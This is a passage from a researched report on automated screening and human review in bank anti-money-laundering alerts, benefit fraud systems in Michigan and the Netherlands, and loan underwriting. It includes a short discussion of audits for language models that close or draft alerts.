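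An alert from April 2011 shows how this stage can fail even when the software flags the right account. SearchSpace flagged a series of cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday-lending business and was one of the bank's top two customers in Kansas City. The analyst found $50,000 payments coming in from Tucker's lenders and 17 withdrawals, and sent the local branch a list of questions. An employee there replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With a 30-day deadline approaching and no explanation for the cash, the analyst closed the alert without filing a SAR. The bank's parent later accepted that, from October 2011, the bank had good reason to suspect Tucker of laundering more than $2 billion through it.

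Cardholders usually complain about payment fraud that a bank misses, but nobody complains about a suspicious activity report (SAR) it failed to file. The bank therefore learns of missed reports only if it looks for them.

### A fixed number of alerts

The vendor of SearchSpace had recommended setting the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, and U.S. Bank did so. With a fixed number, a transaction needs a higher score to raise an alert in a month with more suspicious activity. The bank cut the number from a high of 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. In its memoranda, it usually gave the reasonable explanation that the queries found suspicious activity more often and were a better use of investigators' time. But it also capped alerts from the six of its 22 queries that raised the most.

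For several queries on wire transfers, staff picked which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire report flagged over 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice), and staff reviewed fewer than 100. The bank also had a 90-day rule, perhaps meant to save repeat work. Under this rule, a query raised no new alert on an account that had had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. The rule applied even when the first alert had led to a SAR, so accounts that investigators had just found suspicious got about three months without a new query alert. According to FinCEN, a limited check of three queries in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

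For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when it held over $340 billion in assets, it had 30 by FinCEN's count and 32 by the Justice Department's. U.S. Bank paid its investigators below the market rate, and competitors were hiring them away. As early as 2005, the limits on alerts were "increasingly based on staffing levels", according to an internal document.

In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme wrote to the chief compliance officer that his staff was "stretched dangerously thin". He projected 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007 and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, while staff had grown by 15.6%. He asked for a meeting, got no answer, and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators. Meanwhile, his employees had proposed reviewing every customer named in a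 subpoena or other legal demand to the bank, which they expected to produce 340 alerts a month. He told them this was not practical until there were people to do the work.

### What the bank found below the threshold

In below-threshold testing, reviewers examine a sample of cases just under the alert threshold to see what the system is missing. U.S. Bank's staff sampled items less than 10% outside the alert limit. By October 2009 they had tested 47 such items, and 17 of them (36%, though the officer's memo mistakenly gives 26%) had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that, over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the tested alerts had led to a SAR, depending on the query. FinCEN gives the average as 50%. At that rate, about half of the unread alerts just outside the limit would have involved activity the bank was legally required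 to report.

The 50% comes from tests of four queries that covered only the cases just below the threshold, where suspicious activity should be more common than further down. When the bank later re-examined several six-month periods of past transactions, it generated 24,179 new alerts and filed 2,121 SARs, or about one SAR for every 11 alerts. One SAR can cover several alerts, so the share of alerts worth raising may have been higher, but most of the extra alerts were probably false alarms. If the bank had lowered its thresholds step by step and kept testing, it would have seen the SAR rate fall and could have chosen where to stop.

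The minutes of the meeting that ended the tests gave a false reason, that most of the customers found this way would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed through the normal process. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers did so, and did not account for the delay. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, the shortage of staff, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to read them.

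During the OCC's reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave it documents showing monthly alert targets and test results but didn't disclose that staffing had determined the targets. A regulator can't infer that from a number such as 500. The chief compliance officer also kept the subject from the bank's chief executive by deleting references to alert caps from a presentation prepared for him in 2013.

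A new anti-money-laundering officer, who arrived in 2012, ordered an end to the fixed number of Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank switched to fixed score thresholds, which regulators expect, but it chose scores that would reproduce the old limit, and the number of alerts stayed between 380 and 610 a month. The caps on queries remained until 2014, when a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence of the limits and began asking about them.

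### The late reports and the penalties

In October 2015, the OCC ordered the bank to search past transactions for activity it should have reported, a process called a look-back. FinCEN lists the results by cause.

| Subject of the look-back | Late SARs | Value of reported transactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries (separate review) | 541 | over $90 million |
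| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |
| Western Union transfers at branches | 431 | over $12 million |
| All look-backs | 2,121 | over $700 million |

FinCEN attributes 1,528 of these SARs (the first two rows combined) to the suppression of alerts and puts their value at over $318 million. More than half of the $700 million therefore came from other failings, such as overlooking risky customers and not monitoring transfers by people who had no account with the bank.

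The figures leave out most of the period because each look-back covered only six months of practices that had gone on for years. They also don't measure how much money was laundered, since a SAR records a suspicion. FinCEN did not say how many of the late SARs led to a prosecution.

The payments totaled $613 million, according to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The Justice Department's settlement made up $528 million of this, including $75 million for the OCC, and another $15 million went to the Federal Reserve. The remaining $70 million went to the Treasury as part of FinCEN's $185 million penalty, the rest of which counted as paid through the Justice Department's settlement. The total also covers the Tucker affair and thousands of inaccurate reports on cash transactions, so it wasn't for the alert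 limits alone. By then the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. This was FinCEN's first penalty against a bank compliance officer for failures of this kind, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020). FinCEN said that two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the system inadequate, and that staff memos had warned him about the workload. The blame reached an executive in this case, probably because the warnings to him were in writing. Under Elish's account of moral crumple zones, one would expect it to fall on the investigators, who were closest to the missed cases.

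### The earlier warning from Wachovia

The bank's managers had good reason to know that regulators objected to limiting alerts to match staffing. In March 2010, a month before the second memo asking for more staff, FinCEN fined Wachovia $110 million for failures that included this practice. Wachovia settled without admitting or denying the findings.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) mainly concerns Wachovia's correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at a US bank to make payments there. Wachovia handled more than six million wire transfers a month for these banks and tuned its system to raise around 300 alerts on them, to match the number of staff. Each alert covered 1,400 transactions on average and as many as 30,000, so the number of alerts was not a reliable measure of the investigators' workload. A second system, which looked only at the wire transfers, raised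 as few as 80 alerts in some months. After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, that system sometimes raised more than 500.

Wachovia also rushed its review of the alerts it did raise. In 2008 one unit cleared a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions without referring any for further review. A later check of 100 of these alerts found that 85 showed signs of suspicious activity and should have been referred. The OCC (2010) blamed the weak monitoring of foreign banks primarily on "too much emphasis on staffing considerations when setting alert parameters". After its own review of past activity, Wachovia filed over 4,300 SARs, many of them late.

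### Can a bank avoid fitting alerts to its staff?

Regulators want a bank to decide which activity is risky enough to examine and then hire enough people to examine it. They object when a bank sets the threshold to fit its existing staff. The distinction is not entirely clear, because even a bank that chooses a threshold by risk knows roughly how many alerts the threshold will produce and what the investigators will cost, and this probably influences its choice.

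A bank's response to evidence is a better guide than the form of its alert thresholds to whether it sets them by risk. If below-threshold testing keeps finding activity that the law requires a bank to report, a bank that sets its thresholds by risk will lower them and hire more investigators. At U.S. Bank the tests gave high SAR rates for years, but the bank kept its thresholds and barely changed the number of investigators. An outsider can make this comparison only if the bank runs the tests and keeps the results, so ending the tests was arguably worse than the caps.

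Limiting alerts because of a staff shortage is easier to defend when the shortage is temporary. A bank like the one with 20 analysts might sensibly raise its threshold for the few months it needs to hire, but U.S. Bank kept its limits for at least five years.

Regulators have to press banks on staffing because banks have less reason to hire analysts for money-laundering alerts than for fraud alerts. A bank that misses payment fraud often loses its own money, so it can tell from its accounts when another analyst is worth the salary. A money launderer, however, may be a profitable customer. Tucker's accounts brought in about a tenth of U.S. Bank's profit in the Kansas City market in 2011. The bank pays for every review, and its only financial benefit from filing a SAR is a lower risk of a penalty. If it applied the payment-fraud cost calculation and counted only its own costs, it would set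 the alert threshold too high.

It is harder to say how low the SAR rate just below the threshold must fall before a bank may stop adding reviews. The agencies did not have to decide, because the rates were between 30% and 80%. At 5%, the bank would file one SAR for every 20 extra reviews, and it could reasonably argue that its investigators' time would be better used on other work.

Banning caps on alerts doesn't give a bank more investigators. In another case, FinCEN fined a bank $8 million after its analysts gave alerts too little time and attention and it failed to file reports as a result, according to law firm WBK's note *FINCEN and OCC Announce Civil Money Penalties Against Bank*. If a bank lifts its caps without hiring, the additional alerts may not be read properly. That is harder to spot than alerts that were never raised, because the file shows a completed review.

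### TD Bank and the rules proposed in 2026

TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian bank, kept its costs down at an earlier stage by leaving most transactions out of its monitoring. It pleaded guilty in October 2024, and the penalties came to about $3 billion. The bank admitted that between January 2018 and April 2024 its automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion. Executives had held budgets level under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". Below-threshold testing would not have uncovered this, because the system never scored the unmonitored transactions. The settlement put the bank under independent monitors, and the OCC barred its US banking subsidiaries from growing beyond $434 billion in assets.

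US policy has since moved towards giving banks more discretion. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he would seek to focus the rules on national security and higher-risk areas. He wants them to "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks" (Mondaq, *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program*, 2026). A year later FinCEN proposed new programme rules and withdrew an earlier proposal from July 2024. Under the new proposal, once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying it out, according to FinCEN (2026). Examiners and auditors should also not substitute their own judgement for a bank's risk-based choices, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026).

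U.S. Bank's conduct would still be unlawful under FinCEN's proposal. The proposal's examples of a material failure include a bank that consistently fails to carry out its controls because it lacks resources, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Independent testers would have to assess whether a bank had given its programme enough resources, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The same article reports that FinCEN acknowledges no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

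The harder case is a bank that bases its alert limit on staffing but writes it into its programme as a risk-score threshold, as U.S. Bank did in 2013. An examiner told to respect the bank's judgement would need strong evidence to challenge the threshold. The obvious evidence would be results from checking alerts below it, and a bank that wanted to avoid a challenge would have a motive not to collect them.

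For now, the existing rules apply. The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (26 October 2026) still describes the agencies' rules as proposed. FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after it issues a final rule.

### Software that closes or drafts alerts

A bank can also handle more alerts with the same number of investigators by having a language model, a program that reads and writes text, read each alert first. The model might draft a summary for an investigator or close the alert itself.

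FinCEN's proposal encourages the use of artificial intelligence in general terms. It would give banks credit for effective use of "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools", according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury quotes an assurance that banks that experiment responsibly will face no added risk of enforcement "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". The word "solely" limits that assurance, because a bank would still answer for suspicious activity that its technology missed. Neither passage addresses language models specifically or sets how accurate a model must be before it closes alerts.

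When a model writes the draft, the investigator still makes the decision, but she may read the draft instead of the account records. If the draft leaves out an odd withdrawal, she won't know to look for it. A faster summary also wouldn't have helped with the Tucker alert, because the analyst needed an answer from the branch.

When a model closes an alert, it has the same effect as raising the threshold for that case, because nobody reads the alert and the bank never learns whether it warranted a suspicious activity report (SAR). A bank short of investigators could keep its official thresholds low and adjust the model until it left open only as many alerts as the team could review.

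The check that exposed Wachovia's backlog would work here too. Investigators would reopen a random sample of closed alerts and examine them without seeing the model's reasons. Even if they found no mistakes in the sample, there could be many among the other closed alerts. If the model closed 100,000 alerts a year, 149 audits without a mistake would satisfy a 2% limit, but the model could still have closed almost 2,000 alerts that an investigator should have seen.

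## Benefit fraud in Michigan and the Netherlands: review removed, and review without reasons

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of lying to get unemployment benefits, in most cases without any official looking at the file. In the same years, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick out applications for childcare benefit. An official examined every application the model picked, but didn't know why it had been picked. In both places, strict rules also did harm that a reviewer alone could not have prevented.

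### From a mismatch to a debt

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had said about their work. Five claimants later sued over the system, and a ruling in their case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what happened when the two did not match.

MiDAS first sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If she missed the deadline, the system recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she replied, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The software could not assess intent, which fraud requires.

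The system then issued three notices. Two had the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted on purpose. In the third, the agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency added interest, took her tax refunds and then had money deducted from her wages.

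Many people learned of the accusation too late to appeal. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, got no answer, and a year later charged her $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving letters in her account unread, since she was no longer claiming. But the agency had told her in the emails only to check her account, and it didn't warn her in the questionnaire that it would count silence as fraud.

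The agency's own arithmetic created some of the mismatches. Employers reported wages quarterly but people claimed benefits weekly, so the agency sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging gives her about $462 in every week, so she appears to have lied in the seven weeks when she truthfully reported no wages.

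### What the state found when it checked

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that it comes from a first review, in 2016, of some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system had flagged. The state found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases it reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

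The final review was larger and gave a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, and separates those the computer decided alone from those it passed to an investigator.

| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First review (2016), decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
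| Final review (2017), decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review (2017), computer then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The two figures for computer decisions are compatible. If the final count includes the first batch, as it appears to, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768 findings. The 85% figure is the better one for the automated findings as a whole. Like the IRS figures, it is the share of accusations that were wrong, not a false positive rate.

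Claimants could also still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They would presumably still have owed the benefits, but not the penalty, which was often the larger part of the debt.

Investigators may have contributed to the halved error rate in the table, but the cases that reached them may also have been different, and staff who decided a case used the same decision rules as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the reversals in cases with some staff involvement. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872.

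Wage averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency dropped these findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13% of the cases reviewed. So most of the errors that survived human involvement came from a rule the staff were following, not from carelessness with individual files.

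Another 15% of the reversals, or roughly 1,000 cases, happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A reviewer with time to make a phone call could have caught these errors at the start.

### An examiner's name on the file

Agency records don't always make it clear whether anyone reviewed a case. In the file of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants, an employee is listed as having opened the cases. The later stages are marked "batch", meaning they were automatic, and took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

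In October 2014 the agency sent Michelle Davison a questionnaire at an address where, she said, she no longer lived. The post office returned a later notice sent there. She gave the agency her new address by phone in December, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. Her file has employees' names beside all but one step, yet under the agency's rules, failing to answer the questionnaire was enough to establish intent. She won a late appeal in 2017.

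CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS, and not to agree with it. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which, it said, "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". The approval rule and the culture change would both have discouraged examiners from overriding MiDAS.

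The important objections were to the rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In a later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the agency's director switched off the automated fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The staff could see a pattern across many cases that no claimant could have seen from her own case.

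A better-informed reviewer would have changed many outcomes in Michigan, provided she could also conclude that someone had been overpaid by mistake. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes one example. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested on time. It took his tax refund the following June anyway. When it eventually reviewed the information he had sent, it found that he had been entitled to his benefits all along. It could have read that information before taking the money.

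### Refunds, damages and a new law

In September 2015 a federal official told Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". The agency disputed this, although it had already switched off automated fraud determinations in MiDAS. In February 2017 it settled a federal suit and agreed to keep its reforms (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

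Refunds didn't compensate people for what they had gone through. Bauserman got his money back in 2015, but he and others sued, and in July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people had joined the action (Bridge Michigan, 2024), so the average was around $6,250 before legal fees.

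### What Dutch officials knew about a flag

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. From April 2013 to November 2019, its benefits office ran a model each month on new applications and changes before paying. The model compared each with past applications that had proved correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, such as income and the distance between home and childcare, to give each a risk score between 0 and 1.

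State secretary A.C. van Huffelen told parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that the number of applications officials checked depended on how many officials were available. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to staff. The benefits office also said that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8. In November 2019 the office stopped using the model because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints.

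U.S. Bank had too few investigators, so suspicious transactions went unread. A staff shortage at the benefits office, however, probably spared some families, because being selected for review was enough to delay the payment or increase they had asked for. New applicants could wait one to several months for their money, which put some families into financial difficulty.

The official who opened a selected application saw neither the score nor the reason for it. She checked the application against the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. If the parent didn't send them, or the office failed to record them properly, the office wrongly reduced the benefit.

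Hiding the score guards against one form of automation bias, because a reviewer can't copy a number she doesn't know. But she still knew that the application had been sent to her for a check, which hinted that something was wrong with it. Without the reason, she couldn't tell whether the model had flagged the application for an improbable number of childcare hours, which she could check with the provider, or only for a long journey and a low income, neither of which is an error.

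She also couldn't tell whether nationality had contributed. Officials could see an applicant's nationality, because a foreigner's right to benefit depends on lawful residence. They did not know that the model treated it as a sign of risk.

### What nationality added

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dual nationals with Dutch nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, but not enough on its own to make it high. The office included the indicator partly because a criminal gang had recently used people brought from Bulgaria to claim benefits, and partly because staff found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality.

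The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It noted that none of the indicators measured whether a foreign applicant lived in the country lawfully, which was what mattered for her entitlement. In July 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it didn't use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that this and a related statement were incorrect or incomplete. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, as Nextens reported.

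It is harder to establish how much nationality changed the results. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International describes a "discriminatory loop", in which a self-learning model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and then learned from the cases it had flagged. The model did learn partly from its own selections, but it also learned from some randomly chosen applications. The ministry says that the weight of the nationality indicator fell as officials found more correct applications from non-Dutch parents. By October 2018 the indicator no longer helped to predict errors, and the office removed it from the childcare model. Scorecards that the regulator obtained confirm the removal.

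That is evidence against a loop that kept strengthening this one indicator, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model was fair. Among the 1,000 applications with the highest scores, non-Dutch parents, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were all overrepresented. Van Huffelen said this was partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but conceded that she couldn't rule out bias.

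### The debts came mostly from the recovery rules

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the risk system. This probably overstates the model's role. If officials checked 100 applications a month, they would have checked about 8,000 over the whole period, although the number could be higher if many scored above 0.8. Amnesty's questions and answers on its own report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), call the model a small but important part of the scandal.

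Many parents came under suspicion another way, through a team set up in 2013 that investigated organised fraud. The team often looked into a childcare organisation and the parents who used it. In two investigations, officials asked for the details of every applicant with a particular nationality, without relying on a score to select them. The regulator found this discriminatory too.

The debts were so large because of the law and the way the authority applied it. Suppose a parent has a childcare bill of €12,000, receives €11,000 in benefit and must pay the other €1,000 herself, but can prove that she paid only €600. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading, she would have to repay all €11,000, while a proportionate rule would reclaim only part of it. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the authority's reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

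In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

The office used the model only on advance payments, not in the final settlement after the year ended. The model was meant to catch errors before a parent built up a large debt. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the checks often led to large recoveries anyway, because a small error could remove the right to the benefit. Under a proportionate recovery rule, flagged parents would not have owed a year's benefit over a missing receipt, but they would still have faced delays and demands for documents, and non-Dutch parents would have faced them more often. Even without the model, the existing rule would have ruined families caught by the fraud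 team or in the final settlement.

A Dutch reviewer who knew why an application was flagged could therefore have helped, but less than one in Michigan. She could have asked for one document instead of a whole file, released applications flagged only because of who the parent was, and perhaps objected to the nationality indicator years earlier. But if she found a real but trivial mistake, she would still have had to do what the law required.

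In September 2021 the benefits office, having learned part of this lesson, decided to try a replacement model on 500 applications for housing benefit. The new model selected applications by fixed signs of confusion, such as a rent figure that changed three times in quick succession. The official knew why an application had been selected, told the applicant the reason, and could offer help as well as correct the amount.

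### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Other Dutch authorities also built risk models. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained Rotterdam's model for scoring welfare recipients and used it to show how the scoring put vulnerable groups under suspicion.

Amsterdam tried to avoid this with a model called Smart Check, which selected new welfare applications for closer investigation. Reporters for MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, among others, described it in detail in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and whether she had claimed before. It left out nationality, gender and age, and the city tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The developers chose a type of model whose score they could break down into the contribution of each characteristic, so a reviewer could in principle learn why it had flagged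 someone.

In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. It had been trained on the city's past investigations, and a model can reproduce a pattern in such data even if nationality is not one of its inputs. The developers gave different weights to the training cases until most of the gap disappeared.

When the city tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023, the model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not prove better than caseworkers at choosing cases to investigate, even though it was meant to reduce the number of needless investigations. The city ended the project.

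A better-informed reviewer would hardly have changed this result, because Smart Check's weakness was whom it selected. The city found this out by comparing the model with its own staff before adopting it. The benefits office had evaluated its model's technical performance and yield for years, but van Huffelen admitted that the office hadn't thought enough about the model's purpose or overall results. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

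### The British defence of human review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cites human review to justify a model it still uses to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal fairness analysis from February 2024, which the Guardian reported that December, found statistically significant differences in how the system treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet tested for differences by race or sex. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a member of staff always makes the final decision.

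If the staff are accurate and free to disagree with the flag, that answer covers wrongful refusals, but not the burden of being checked. Suppose the software flags 400 of 10,000 honest claimants in one group and 200 of 10,000 in another. Even if a reviewer correctly clears all 600, twice as many people in the first group as in the second will have waited for money they needed, and she can't change that through her decisions on their cases.

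## Lending: which applications go to an underwriter, and what the law requires

A lender can automatically approve or refuse a loan application, or refer it to an underwriter, the employee who judges whether the borrower is likely to repay. An underwriter can ask for documents and wait days for them, while a payment analyst often has only minutes, so the underwriter has a better chance of finding information missing from the software's data. Field studies differ on how well underwriters use that chance. In Europe, an applicant's legal rights can depend on whether the underwriter really took part in the decision.

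### How a mortgage reaches an underwriter

Many American lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company. Before lending, they usually run the application through the company's program, Desktop Underwriter, which combines the applicant's credit report with her income, debts, savings and property details. The program returns one of the four recommendations listed in Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*.

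| Recommendation | Meaning | What the lender can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's other rules | Check the documents and lend |
| Approve/Ineligible | The risk is acceptable, but the loan breaks another rule, such as a size limit | Change the loan or find another buyer |
| Refer with Caution | The risk is too high for the program to approve | Underwrite by hand, or refuse |
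| Out of Scope | The program can't assess this kind of loan | Underwrite by hand |

Applications that the Desktop Underwriter program marks "Refer with Caution" carry a greater risk of serious delinquency than approved ones, according to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* (2019). If the data were accurate, the lender can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a Desktop Underwriter loan. The lender can correct any mistakes and resubmit the application, have an underwriter assess it under separate rules, or turn the applicant down, which the program never does.

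Approval isn't fully automatic either, because someone at the lender has to confirm that the figures match the documents. The program helps by displaying "potential red flag" messages about inconsistencies. But Fannie Mae cautions that the documents the program recommends may not be adequate for every borrower.

Car lenders often automate more of the process. dotData, a software vendor and so not a neutral source, says lenders' systems approve the safest applications, reject those that trigger a "knock out" rule, and send the rest to manual review, which often ends in rejection or in the applicant giving up. It says most underwriters can process 80 to 120 applications a month, and each application typically costs $40 to $70 to process. At that pace an application takes well over an hour, around ten times as long as an alert at the hypothetical bank whose analysts each read 1,200 a month.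 The same costs as in payment fraud determine which applications are worth that much time.

When a lender has too few underwriters, it can keep referred applicants waiting or refuse them without reading their applications. It loses some good customers this way but never finds out which ones, because it sees repayment only on the loans it makes (the selective labels problem). It therefore gets little warning if its referral band is too narrow.

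### What an underwriter can find out

Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month, and the payments on her debts and the new mortgage total $2,400 a month. Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) defines the ratio as monthly obligations divided by monthly income, so hers is 48%. The usual ceiling is 50% for loans that Desktop Underwriter approves. For loans underwritten by hand, it is 36%, or up to 45% if the borrower has a good enough credit score and enough savings. If the program refers her application as too risky to approve, her ratio is also over the limit for manual underwriting.

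An underwriter who reads the credit report may notice a $600 car payment that belongs to the applicant's mother, who has the same name. Without it, the applicant's obligations fall to $1,800 and her debt-to-income ratio to 36%. Errors like this are common enough that Fannie Mae has rules on them. *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) includes a part on debts that aren't the applicant's.

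Irregular income is another reason to look more closely. A roofer who earns most of his money between April and October will look poor on a bank statement from January, but an underwriter can ask for two years of tax returns and his signed contracts. The underwriter can also consider assets, since a retired applicant with a small pension and $400,000 in savings is a better risk than her monthly income suggests.

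In each case the underwriter helps mainly by finding a fact and correcting the record. The lender can then often resubmit the application and let the software weigh the new figures. The two best-known field experiments on lending seem to support different conclusions about whether the underwriter should also weigh them herself.

### Letting lenders adjust the recommendation

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. The suppliers belonged to a network called Credit2B, which used a neural network to score every customer from 0 to 100 on the chance of paying on time and to recommend a credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so it could hardly study each one.

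The researchers worked with Credit2B to add a slider to the screen. It started at the recommended limit, and suppliers could move it up or down to reflect their own expertise and private information. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave the slider to a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers, who did not know they were in an experiment. The other half kept the old screen.

Suppliers with the slider moved 18% further from the recommendations than the control group, but they didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, which suggests that their private information was mostly good news about customers the model had underrated.

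Over the next two months, late payment fell in both groups, and the reduction was 13% larger among suppliers with the slider. They also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. The whole benefit came from customers that were private companies without social media accounts. When the customer was a public company, or a private one that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without. They did worse with customers that many suppliers were competing for.

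Poor judgement could explain the losses on contested customers, but the suppliers may have accepted more risk to win sales. Orders grew 68% more in the slider group. That effect seems too large to take at face value after so short a trial, especially as the order data relied partly on customers' own projections.

The study's main measure of "default" is mild, counting bills that were up to 30 days late. Two months is also too short to see many real losses. Costello and colleagues had not registered their subgroups in advance, though they chose them from existing theory and checked them with an automated method. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The platform didn't record slider movements, so the researchers inferred the slider's use from the amounts lent.

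The control group also used some discretion. Across the sample, actual lending differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The experiment therefore compares two levels of human discretion and can't show how the model would have performed alone.

### Underwriters against an equation

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized trial of automated underwriting without human help. A large American car lender introduced the software in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to the software or an underwriter. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit, at interest rates of around 19%.

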